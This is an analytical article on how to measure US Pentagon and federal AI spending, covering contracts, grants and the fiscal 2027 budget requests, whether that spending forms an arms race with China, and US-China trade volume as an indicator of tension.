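Researchers publishing with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have counted federal AI contracts three times since 2022. They include any contract whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI", whether or not it pays for research. The latest count, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, 1,319 of them from the Pentagon.

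The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, but their ceilings totaled $91.8 billion. A ceiling is the most the government could spend under a contract. Under many AI contracts, an agency agrees on terms and a ceiling at the start, then orders work as it needs it. For example, an Army office might sign a five-year contract with a ceiling of $30 million and order $2 million of work in the first year. It would then have obligated $2 million, and it might never order the other $28 million.

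| Year of study | Period, according to the 2026 study | Obligated | Combined ceilings | Obligated as share of ceilings | Pentagon's share of ceilings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% | 98.9% |

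Ceilings have grown much faster than obligations. In the 2024 study, the Pentagon's ceilings rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, about sixteenfold, while the money it had committed rose from $190 million to $557 million, about threefold, according to TIME.

*The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) treats contract ceilings as a sign of the government's future demand for AI, but its data suggest that many ceilings reflect administrative convenience. The government had not obligated any money under 226 new contracts with ceilings of $15 million and 25 with ceilings of $30 million. Larson, Denford and colleagues suspect that officials chose the largest amount they had authority to sign for. The ceilings on those 251 contracts add up to $4.1 billion, or 91 percent of the total for all contracts in the study.

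That leaves about $420 million in ceilings for all other contracts combined, less than the $675 million the study reports as obligated. A contract's ceiling should be at least as high as the amount obligated under it, so the records may lack ceilings for some contracts.

Adding up ceilings can also count the same money more than once. The Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a shared $9 billion cloud computing contract, according to CSET. If the records listed the full ceiling for each company, the total would be $36 billion.

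Obligations are a better guide to growth, but the 966 percent increase that Denford and colleagues report compares periods of different lengths, so it is not a growth rate. The length of the middle period is also uncertain, because the 2024 study describes its new contracts as covering the single year ending in August 2023. The study's totals also seem to include older contracts, because it lists 657 Pentagon contracts but only 489 new contracts across the whole government.

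Even if the government had obligated the entire $675 million in one year, the average would have been about $56 million a month, compared with about $240 million a month in the latest period. On these figures, obligations under contracts labeled as AI have grown at least fourfold. Some of the increase may come from relabeling, since an office that once described a project as data analysis has good reason to call it AI when its leaders are asking for such projects.

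The search term "AI" may also have matched some contracts because of the company's name rather than the work. In the first period, AI Solutions had the most contracts, and AI Signal Research led by contract value.

The latest total works out to about $2.9 billion a year. The Pentagon's contract obligations of all kinds reached $521 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Even if nearly all of the $2.9 billion is the Pentagon's, contracts that mention AI make up only about half a percent of its contract obligations.

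### Why other counts differ

Other counts show much slower growth up to 2024. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts federal AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion over those three fiscal years. Defense obligations made up $4.0 billion of that and grew by only 1 percent from the first year to the last. In an analysis for Fortune, *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million*, Hays (2024) found about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts over roughly two years, 20 percent more than in 2021 and 2022.

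Deltek's annual figure for the Pentagon is about four times Fortune's, probably because Deltek uses a broader definition. Deltek attributes a peak in fiscal 2023 partly to orders under the Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services contract, which a search for "AI" in contract titles would miss.

Neither count contradicts the growth Brookings found, because both stop in 2024 and the latest Brookings period runs to March 2026. If all three are roughly right, most of the increase came after fiscal 2024. The Trump administration's push for AI could plausibly explain that, but no one has published a year-by-year breakdown of the Brookings data to confirm the timing.

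Keyword counts leave out a lot of military AI. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System gives the armed forces a tool for viewing and working with data, but Hays found that government records did not describe the contract as related to AI. It could be worth up to $480 million over five years, though the only order at the time was for $70 million. CSET separately counted 806 federal contracts since 2005 that mentioned AI or machine learning, worth $536 million in total, more than half of it spent in 2022. CSET warned that this total was probably too low because it left out purchases in which AI was only one component or the description did not mention AI.

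USAspending.gov also omits "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon pay companies to develop technology without following the usual contracting rules. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*, notes that the Pentagon's AI office relies heavily on these agreements. They do appear in the Federal Procurement Data System, so an analyst who uses only USAspending.gov will get a lower total.

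The public cannot see some of the Pentagon's AI activity at all. For its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office chose which Pentagon projects to examine from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Without that list, outsiders cannot work out what share of the Pentagon's AI projects the public contract data cover.

### What grants can show

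Grants pay for exploratory research that may lead nowhere, and any military use is usually years away. Across the federal government, about 76 percent of all grants from 2017 to May 2023 went to academic recipients and about 9 percent to companies, according to Schoeberl and Dohmen. An increase in AI grants therefore shows mainly that more university researchers have money to study AI, not that the armed forces have better drones or could use the research if it succeeded.

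The Pentagon gives a larger share of its AI grants to companies than most agencies do. Companies received 23 percent of all federal AI grants, and seven of the ten agencies that gave companies the largest share of their AI grants were part of the Pentagon. But Pentagon grants to companies were often smaller than those to universities, so the companies' share of the money was smaller than their share of the grants. Most of the companies were small. Among federal AI grant recipients that Schoeberl and Dohmen could find in a business database, 78 percent had 100 or fewer employees.

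Grant numbers also changed little as interest in AI grew. The government awarded an average of about 3,200 AI grants a year, and AI's share of all grants stayed at 8 to 9 percent from 2017 to 2022. AI was already a priority for the Army, Navy and Air Force, which each devoted about a quarter of their grants to it. Counting federal AI grants alone would not have revealed the increase in AI contracts that Brookings found in 2022 and 2023.

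CSET weighted grants and contracts equally, although contracts were worth about ten times as much in late 2020. Page and colleagues had read the crowd's forecasts as evidence for the two tense scenarios, but the actual departures were 0.4 for contracts and −0.3 for grants. Their simple average is about zero, which favors neither the tense scenarios nor the calm one. The dollar-weighted average is about 0.3, just enough to count as a moderate departure toward the tense scenarios under CSET's labels.

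## The Pentagon's AI budget requests

Budget requests show what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI, and they come out much earlier than grants and contracts, which show what it has already committed. The Pentagon asked for $0.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2021 and $58.5 billion for AI and military command systems for fiscal 2027, an apparent increase of more than 70 times. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition, and most of the rest is money that Congress had not provided by early December 2026 and may never provide.

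### Three totals for one year

Estimates for a single year can differ more than fivefold depending on the definition used. The Pentagon's fiscal 2020 request included $0.9 billion for AI, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion in AI-related research and development that year. A CSET team estimated roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year for fiscal 2018 to 2020, although it counted only the early stages of research.

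*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) is based on a search of the armed services' budget documents for terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "image processing". The documents describe spending at three levels: program elements, the projects within them, and the smaller pieces of work within most projects, which the paper calls components. If the description of a $300 million program element mentions AI, but only one $20 million component works on it, the AI total rises by $300 million or $20 million, depending on which level the analyst counts.

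Estimates of the Pentagon's AI spending can differ widely depending on whether they count whole programs or only the components that mention AI. For example, the Air Force's University Research Initiatives program was due to cost $1.15 billion from fiscal 2018 to 2024. Its description lists AI as a research topic alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks, but none of its six components mentions AI.

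Adding up only the components that mention AI gives $5.9 billion over the three years. Adding up whole program elements gives almost the same total, but only by coincidence. For advanced technology development, the first method gives $1.3 billion and the second gives $0.2 billion. The broadest estimate, $11.6 billion, counts whole program elements that mention AI, plus AI projects and components found elsewhere.

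Konaev and colleagues warned that program managers may have added AI terms to descriptions of work that involved little AI, because interest in the technology was high. They advised readers to treat the totals as a sign of the Pentagon's priorities rather than purely as sums of money.

They also found that 198 of the 287 AI components also counted as autonomy, meaning the ability of machines to choose their own actions, while 591 of the 789 autonomy components had no AI terms. Adding the AI and autonomy totals therefore counts some work twice, and using autonomy spending as a substitute for AI spending includes a lot of work that may have nothing to do with AI.

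### What each year's label covered

The Pentagon's headline figures have changed their labels almost every time.

| Fiscal year | Figure | What the label covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 request | $0.9 billion | AI systems |
| 2020 request | $3.7 billion | Unmanned systems |
| 2021 request | $0.8 billion | AI, including the Pentagon's AI center and Project Maven |
| 2021 request | $1.7 billion | Autonomy, including teams of people and machines |
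| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Unmanned vehicles, AI weapons, counter-drone networks and their software |
| 2027 request | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control, including data centers |
| 2027 request | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |

The Pentagon's fiscal 2021 request for autonomy was less than half its fiscal 2020 request for unmanned systems. The difference probably reflects a narrower label rather than a cut, since some unmanned systems, such as remotely piloted aircraft, are not necessarily autonomous.

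The fiscal 2026 figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from Artificial-Weapons, an anonymous website. For fiscal 2020, the site gives about $2 billion for autonomous systems, while the Arms Control Association gives $3.7 billion for unmanned systems. Growth up to fiscal 2026 was nearly sevenfold or less than fourfold, depending on which fiscal 2020 figure is used. The table can't show when the growth began because it has no comparable figures for the four years in between.

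The best way to compare the AI requests for fiscal 2021 and 2027 is to break down the 2027 total. The Pentagon comptroller's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $2.2 billion for AI research and development, nearly three times the $0.8 billion requested for 2021. But the 2021 figure also built on funding for Project Maven, an effort to apply AI to military intelligence. Adding the $2.3 billion requested for Maven's successor and a related targeting network in 2027 gives $4.5 billion, between five and six times the 2021 figure. A reasonable estimate of growth under something like the old label is therefore three to six times, not adjusted for inflation. The rest of the 70-fold increase comes from activities that the old label did not clearly include, above all a very large data center program.

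### Inside the fiscal 2027 request

The larger of the request's two main totals is $58.5 billion for AI and for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The other is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that took over the Biden administration's Replicator program for buying thousands of cheap drones.

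| Part of the request | Amount | Depends on reconciliation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI and command and control** | **$58.5 billion** | |
| "Sovereign" AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Yes |
| Putting AI into existing systems and work | $6.8 billion | Not specified |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Not specified |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion | Not specified |
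| Not itemized | $1.2 billion | Not specified |
| **Defense Autonomous Warfare Group** | **$54.6 billion** | |
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | Yes |
| Defenses against drones | $14.4 billion | Yes |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Yes |
| Software for drones to work together | $4.5 billion | Yes |
| Training, personnel and exercises | $4.3 billion | Yes |
| Base budget | $1.0 billion | No |

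"Sovereign" here means that the government would own the computers. The word is slightly misleading because, according to the Department of War, the plan also includes facilities that contractors would own and run. The Pentagon wants large central data centers, regional ones near its overseas commands, and containers of computing equipment that troops could take into the field.

The request also contains a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. This is almost certainly the procurement part of the $46 billion, so adding the two figures would count $4.2 billion twice. All of the $4.2 billion is mandatory money, and the Pentagon's breakdown of its $350 billion mandatory request has only one entry with that name, for $46 billion. The entries in that breakdown already add up to the full $350 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request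 to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* instead treats the $4.2 billion as the cost of the whole program.

The line had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, but the Pentagon was already buying computers for AI under other lines. It justifies the new program partly by criticizing the disconnected clusters of AI chips that its offices have bought one at a time. Nobody has published a total for that earlier spending.

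The DAWG's $53.6 billion in mandatory funding is the same $53.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for "Drone Dominance". In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* described this as falling outside the fiscal 2027 request, but it was probably the same money. Adding up all three announcements would give more than $150 billion for a program of about $54 billion.

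Even the comptroller's own documents label spending inconsistently. In one place, the *Overview Book* gives $20.6 billion as the total for defenses against unmanned systems, including $14.4 billion from Drone Dominance. In another, it describes the same $20.6 billion as an addition to Drone Dominance that also pays for attack drones and a refueling aircraft. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides, uses the second description.

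The AI infrastructure and the drone program do not overlap, because the mandatory request lists them separately, but the smaller items might. The $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems includes AI for sensing and maneuvering, some of which could be for drones. If there is no overlap, the two totals add up to $113.1 billion, of which at least $99.6 billion, or 88 percent, depends on reconciliation. The share could be slightly higher, because the $58.5 billion may include $2.9 billion in mandatory money that the Pentagon requested for a classified AI program and several demonstration projects.

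Little of this money is for AI research, which is what CSET set out to track. The $2.2 billion for AI research and development is less than 4 percent of the AI total. The Pentagon's whole science and technology budget would fall from $27.8 billion to $25.7 billion, partly because one-time funding in fiscal 2026 let it start some work early. Account titles alone wouldn't show how little of the AI money is for research. The Pentagon requested the DAWG's entire $54.6 billion as research and development money, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, even though much of it would buy drones and pay for logistics. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the request, said the Pentagon can buy equipment from that account but doesn't typically buy one item in large lots that way.

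### What Congress had done by December 2026

Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon was seeking so much through reconciliation because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money, because many of the increases were meant to be one-time, and because technologies such as drones were changing quickly. The plan depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill in an election year.

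*‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators were playing down the chances of such a bill. The same month, the House Appropriations Committee released a $1 trillion defense bill (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). Committee members called the Pentagon's approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. By August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defense budget had worked through the request, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026).

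The Senate Appropriations Committee published its bill in November. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that reconciliation money does not continue under a stopgap law, and that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defense money.

Little of the nearly $69 billion that the committee moved into its annual bill would go to the AI programs. The DAWG would get an additional $3 billion. About $56 billion seems to have gone to long-term munitions contracts, the F-35 fighter and Golden Dome, a planned national missile defense system. That leaves about $10 billion for everything else, so even if all of it went to sovereign AI infrastructure, the bill would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion. In its list of drone funding, the committee calls the DAWG the Defense Autonomous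 *Working* Group and says the bill spreads the drone money across the armed services, so a search for the office's usual name could miss much of that money.

The bill still needed a vote in the full Senate and an agreement with the House, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*. On December 5, Hegseth was still urging Congress to pass the president's whole budget, including money for drones and for American companies to "leapfrog in superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The White House is not considering reconciliation for 2027, according to Defense Daily, and Democrats will control both chambers in the new year.

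Congress had therefore enacted none of the $46 billion for sovereign AI or the $53.6 billion for drones. But Pentagon officials have said that a separate request to pay for the war with Iran could include weapons from the fiscal 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has also said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones, which could let drone spending rise even if the total defense budget did not.

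### Four growth rates for one program

The DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Its growth in fiscal 2027 depends on which figure the analyst compares with that.

| Fiscal 2027 figure | Amount | Growth from fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole request | $54.6 billion | 24,070% |
| Request for annual appropriations only | About $1.0 billion | About 340% |
| Senate committee's bill | About $4.0 billion | About 1,670% |
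| Enacted by December 5, 2026 | At most about $226 million a year | 0% |

The first two rates follow the same formula:

($54,600 million − $225.9 million) ÷ $225.9 million = 240.7, or 24,070 percent

($1,000 million − $225.9 million) ÷ $225.9 million = 3.43, or about 340 percent

The Senate figure is correct only if the committee's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion already in the annual request. The last row is correct only if all of the office's fiscal 2026 money came from annual appropriations, which a stopgap law generally continues at the old rate. If some came from reconciliation, the current rate is lower than shown.

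These numbers support different conclusions. The whole request suggests that the Pentagon is transforming itself around autonomous weapons. The annual request suggests a young office that is growing quickly, while the enacted money suggests that it has not grown so far. The whole request is the best measure of what the administration would like. The Senate bill is probably the best guide to what the Pentagon will actually be able to spend, since the senators who wrote it control part of the outcome and have already rejected most of the request.

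The two budgets behind the 24,070 percent increase also cover different activities. In fiscal 2026 the DAWG was a small office that tested and bought drones. The 2027 request would add counter-drone defenses at more than 250 sites, a logistics network and training programs, some of which other parts of the Pentagon already handle. The 340 percent increase amounts to less than $0.8 billion, or under 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget.

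### Does the spending amount to an arms race?

The *Overview Book* says the Pentagon needs its new data centers to "win the AI arms race". Five years earlier, the American defense analyst Paul Scharre had argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Texas National Security Review, 2021) that no such race existed. He tested the idea against a definition the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979.

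Under Wallace's definition, an arms race requires two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Their foreign and defense policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. The increases must come from the military rivalry, not from unrelated domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example.

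Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and capability, but he thought AI did not meet the one about spending. He used Bloomberg Government's estimate of $5 billion, the highest of the three figures for fiscal 2020, which was still only about 0.7 percent of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion. He added that most AI investment was private and did not go into weapons.

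This argument has a gap because Wallace's test concerns how fast military spending grows, while Scharre's figure is AI's share of the budget at one moment. A small program can grow very quickly, but its share does limit how much it can add to growth in the total. When the Pentagon was spending $5 billion on AI, it would have had to add $70 billion, fourteen times that amount, for AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent in a year.

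The fiscal 2027 request came close to doing that. The sovereign AI program and the increase for the DAWG add up to about $100 billion, or 10 percent of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget of $1,009 billion. If drones and their logistics count as AI, the requested military AI spending is at least close to large enough to matter.

Without reconciliation, the result is very different.

| | AI and command and control | With the DAWG added |
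| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the whole request | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Share of the request without reconciliation | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The second row is close to Scharre's later estimate, given in a podcast interview with Rodriguez, that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In the same interview, he called the US-China contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that is better at using the technology. His 2021 conclusion therefore still holds for the money that Congress seems likely to provide, but it would not hold for the full request. The Pentagon describes both large programs as multi-year investments, however, and if it spent the full $99.6 billion evenly over five years, it would spend about $20 billion a year.

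Wallace's threshold of 10 percent real growth applies to total military spending, and the United States may already have crossed it. The Pentagon's budget rose 17 percent, from $862 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009 billion in fiscal 2026. Inflation would have had to exceed 6 percent to bring real growth below the threshold. The fiscal 2027 request would add another 44 percent, but only 9 percent if Congress provided just the $1,100 billion in discretionary money. These figures measure the money Congress makes available, while Wallace measured money spent, which rises more slowly when the Pentagon takes years to commit a one-time sum. The two countries would meet Wallace's definition only if China's spending also grew abnormally.

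### Other reasons for a budget to grow

The cause is the hardest condition to test. President Trump told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December that he wanted $1.5 trillion "because China and other countries are developing at an enormous pace", according to Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*. Such statements are weak evidence, since people asking for money have a reason to mention rivals. The language also predates the spending. In 2020, when AI made up less than 1 percent of the budget, the Air Force's chief buyer was warning of a "digital arms race with China".

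The war with Iran is an alternative explanation. Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the request for drones and air defenses to their use in that war. Saltzman (2026), the head of the Space Force, said in written testimony to Congress that the Department of the Air Force's request addressed shortfalls revealed by the campaign against Iran. The Pentagon also says that its drone program builds on lessons from recent conflicts. The $14.4 billion for defending bases against drones would make sense after such a war whether relations with China were good or bad, so it does little to distinguish CSET's tense scenarios from the calm one.

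Another possible motive is support for domestic industry. The largest part of the mandatory request, $113 billion, is for American mines, factories and suppliers. In its briefing slides, the Pentagon promises that its spending on research and equipment will create hundreds of thousands of jobs, and the drone program includes money meant to persuade manufacturers to expand. Some of this is preparation for a possible war with China, but a government that wanted to revive manufacturing for its own sake could have written much the same request. Wallace's definition would exclude the second motive, and the budget documents don't separate the two.

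Relabeling may have inflated the contract counts, and it could have raised the request too. The sovereign AI program is too large for relabeling to explain, but the smaller items are more susceptible to it. The $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems covers analysis, automation, communication and "other military and business activities", which is broad enough to include a lot of ordinary software.

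*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, objects more broadly to the label, arguing that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons. It also notes that AI statistics are so numerous that a careful selection can support any story. The fiscal 2027 request is a good example, since the same documents can be cited to show either a 70-fold increase in AI funding or an 8 percent cut in science and technology.

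Scharre saw risks in the competition even without an arms race. He preferred the term "security dilemma", in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less secure. He worried that both militaries would automate decisions to keep up with each other's speed, or put AI into service before testing it properly. He pointed to the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. An analyst looking for the same problem in military AI would need test records, because a program that skips tests can have the same budget as one that completes them.

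## The volume of trade between the United States and China

The Pentagon's budget can grow for reasons unrelated to China, such as the war with Iran. Trade should reflect relations between the two countries more directly, because governments on bad terms impose tariffs and restrictions, and companies that expect more of these measures buy and sell elsewhere. CSET used trade as an indicator of US-China tensions. Trade fell by 29 percent in 2025, when the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods. But it had reached a record in 2022, even though the United States cut China off from advanced chips that year.

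Trade also has practical advantages as an indicator. The Census Bureau has published the figures every month for decades, so there is a long trend to project. They appear about five weeks after the month ends. Those for September 2026 came out on November 4, and October's are due on December 8, according to the schedule in U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, January 2026* (2026). Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) named both trade and Pentagon AI grants as clearly observable metrics, but only trade turned out to be one, since nobody could settle the question on grants in 2021.

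### What the total includes

The measure is American imports from China plus American exports to China, counting goods only. The Census Bureau compiles it from all customs documents rather than a sample. Import values exclude freight, insurance and tariffs, so a higher tariff doesn't inflate the total. Goods that originated in China count as imports from China even if they arrive from another country. Exports include foreign goods that were imported into the United States and then re-exported to China.

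Goods trade figures leave out services, which can follow a different trend. Figures in *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) imply that services trade with China, which includes tourism, university fees and software licenses, grew from about $77 billion in 2024 to $80 billion in 2025, while goods trade fell sharply.

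| Year | US-China trade in goods | Change from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $635 billion | |
| 2018 | $660 billion | +4% |
| 2019 | $560 billion | −15% |
| 2020 | $560 billion | 0% |
| 2021 | $655 billion | +17% |
| 2022 | $690 billion | +5% |
| 2023 | $577 billion | −16% |
| 2024 | $585 billion | +2% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | −29% |
| 2026, January to September | $299 billion | |

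The totals up to 2022 are rounded to the nearest $5 billion. Those for 2023 to 2025 are on a balance-of-payments basis, which is slightly different from the basis used for earlier years, but totals on the two bases differed by less than half a percent over the last three quarters of 2025. The Census Bureau revises its country totals every June, and in June 2026 it revised goods trade as far back as 2021. These revisions are usually small compared with the changes in the table.

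### Three forecasts that were too low

Foretell's crowd underestimated US-China trade three years in a row. According to CSET, its average forecast for 2020 was about $510 billion, which was $50 billion too low.

Even the crowd's final forecast for trade in 2021 was more than $110 billion too low. Americans who couldn't travel or eat out during the pandemic bought more furniture, electronics and exercise equipment, and much of it came from China. The resulting increase in trade had little to do with relations between the two governments.

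The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *What will total U.S. trade volume with China be in 2022?* (2021) closed in November 2021. The crowd gave a 56 percent chance to a total between $525 billion and $650 billion, and a 30 percent chance to the correct range, $650 billion to $775 billion. It gave a 12 percent chance to a total below $525 billion and a 2 percent chance to one above $775 billion. The average forecast implied by these probabilities was about $610 billion, roughly $80 billion too low.

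By the time the question closed, Census Bureau figures for the first nine months of 2021 showed that trade was clearly recovering. Yet the crowd put a 68 percent chance on a 2022 total of $650 billion or less, which would have been a fall from 2021. The question's introduction may have encouraged this forecast by describing an escalating trade war and a pandemic that had further reduced trade. Forecasters who expected the politics to get worse were right, but trade did not fall below the crowd's forecast for 2020 until 2025.

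### Record trade and new export controls in the same year

In October 2022, the United States barred companies from supplying China with advanced computing chips, or the equipment to make them, without a special license. This was one of the most hostile economic measures either country had taken, and it was aimed directly at AI. Yet trade in goods between the two countries that year was the highest ever in dollar terms. An analyst who treated rising trade as a sign of falling tension would have concluded that relations were improving.

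Trade fell by 16 percent in 2023, but nearly all of the decline was in imports from China, which the chip controls did not restrict. A delayed effect of the controls, which came late in 2022, would be expected mainly in American exports, and those fell only from about $154 billion to $149 billion. The fall in imports may reflect other tensions, including companies' wish to depend less on Chinese suppliers, but it also followed two years of unusually heavy buying.

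Total trade between the United States and China is a better sign of a general break between the countries, as in CSET's Domestic & Securitized scenario, than of a contest over one technology. Most of what they sell each other is ordinary goods such as clothes, phones and soybeans, and a government can restrict the few products it considers dangerous while leaving the rest alone. Heavy trade can therefore continue under tight security controls, which is close to CSET's Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, in which technology companies want open trade and the government worries about leaks.

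### Tariffs, truces and a court ruling

The drop in trade in 2025 had a much clearer political cause. President Trump put new tariffs on Chinese goods in February and March, then announced tariffs on nearly every country in April. The United States and China retaliated against each other until the new American tariffs on China reached 145 percent. They agreed to a truce in May and extended it in August. Seasonally adjusted data from the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis show how trade changed.

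| Period | Imports from China | Exports to China | Total | Main event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quarter of 2024 | $110 billion | $36 billion | $146 billion | |
| January to March 2025 | $112 billion | $32 billion | $144 billion | First new tariffs |
| April to June 2025 | $67 billion | $26 billion | $93 billion | Tariffs peak, then a truce |
| July to September 2025 | $68 billion | $27 billion | $95 billion | Truce extended |
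| October to December 2025 | $61 billion | $22 billion | $83 billion | Trump and Xi meet |
| January to March 2026 | $68 billion | $28 billion | $96 billion | Court strikes down tariffs |
| April to June 2026 | $72 billion | $31 billion | $103 billion | |

Trade was at its lowest level of the year in the quarter when Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce, at an air base in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The United States cut its tariff rate on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, counting older tariffs, and China allowed purchases of American farm products, according to *Торговый оборот США и Китая за сентябрь вырос на 14,6%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. Companies had placed many of that quarter's orders before the meeting. American exports recovered in the next quarter, which is consistent with the promised farm purchases. An analyst watching only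 the trade data would have missed the improvement in relations when it happened.

The recovery in 2026 is harder to interpret. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs because he had misused an emergency law, and the administration replaced them with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on many products (Cohen, 2026, *The U.S. trade deficit narrowed to $105.0 billion in September*). The ruling made Chinese goods cheaper for Americans, but it concerned the president's powers, so it was not a sign of friendlier relations. Trade would probably have recovered somewhat even if the two governments had stopped talking.

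In September 2026, after four days of negotiations in New York and Washington, the United States and China each agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods and to extend their existing trade arrangements until January 10, 2027, according to 24 часа's *Търговията между Китай и САЩ е нараснала с 4,1%* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese customs data. Trade between the two countries that month was $41.1 billion, 14.6 percent more than in August. Much of the increase was probably seasonal, because American shops stock up for the holidays in early autumn. The talks ended a week before the end of the month, too late to explain it. The American trade deficit with China in September was $21.9 billion before seasonal adjustment and $17.9 billion after it.

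Trade has partly recovered since the truce stopped its decline, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was still about 30 percent below its 2024 average.

### Goods rerouted through other countries

US tariffs on Chinese goods encourage companies to ship to the United States from other countries. Suppose a Chinese company sells $100 million of internet routers to American shops each year, and a new tariff makes those sales unprofitable. The company could respond in several ways.

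| What the company does | Recorded imports from China | Recorded imports from Vietnam | Chinese content in the routers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ships them directly, as before | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Ships them through Vietnam with a false label of origin | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Sends $70 million of parts to Vietnam for assembly there | $0 | $100 million | $70 million |
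| Makes the routers and all their parts in Vietnam | $0 | $100 million | $0 |

US-China trade falls by $100 million in each of the last three cases, but American dependence on China ends only in the last case and doesn't change in the second. The third case is legal if assembly changes the product enough for customs officials to treat it as Vietnamese. Shipping the finished routers through Vietnam with an accurate label would not change the trade figure, because the United States would still record them as Chinese.

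The trade data are consistent with rerouting. From January to July 2026, American imports from China were $37.6 billion lower than in the same months of 2025, while imports from Vietnam were $43.3 billion higher. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group that wants less dependence on imports, calls Vietnam an outpost for Chinese and other multinationals. If Chinese parts made up half the value of the additional Vietnamese goods, a share chosen only for illustration, those parts would offset nearly $22 billion of the decline in imports from China, leaving a net decline of about $16 billion.

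U.S. imports from Mexico, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam all reached record highs in July 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *July 2026 Press Highlights* (2026). For Mexico, Taiwan and Thailand, most of this year's increase probably comes from American companies buying computers for AI data centers, given that computers and their accessories led the growth in total U.S. imports. Combined imports from the three countries rose by $144 billion in the first seven months of the year, and about 96 percent of that was in what the Census Bureau calls advanced technology products, which include computers, chips, aircraft and medicines. Imports of such products from China fell by only $12 billion, so goods diverted from China could explain only a small part of the increase.

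The AI boom raises tension between the United States and China, but it also increases US trade with China's neighbors. An analyst who treated all the growth in Asian and Mexican exports to the United States as rerouted Chinese trade would therefore greatly overestimate the amount of rerouting.

### Rising prices and early purchases

The series is in current dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. The 2022 record was less than 5 percent above the 2018 total, and the four years between them included the fastest inflation in decades, so the quantity of goods traded in 2022 may not have been a record.

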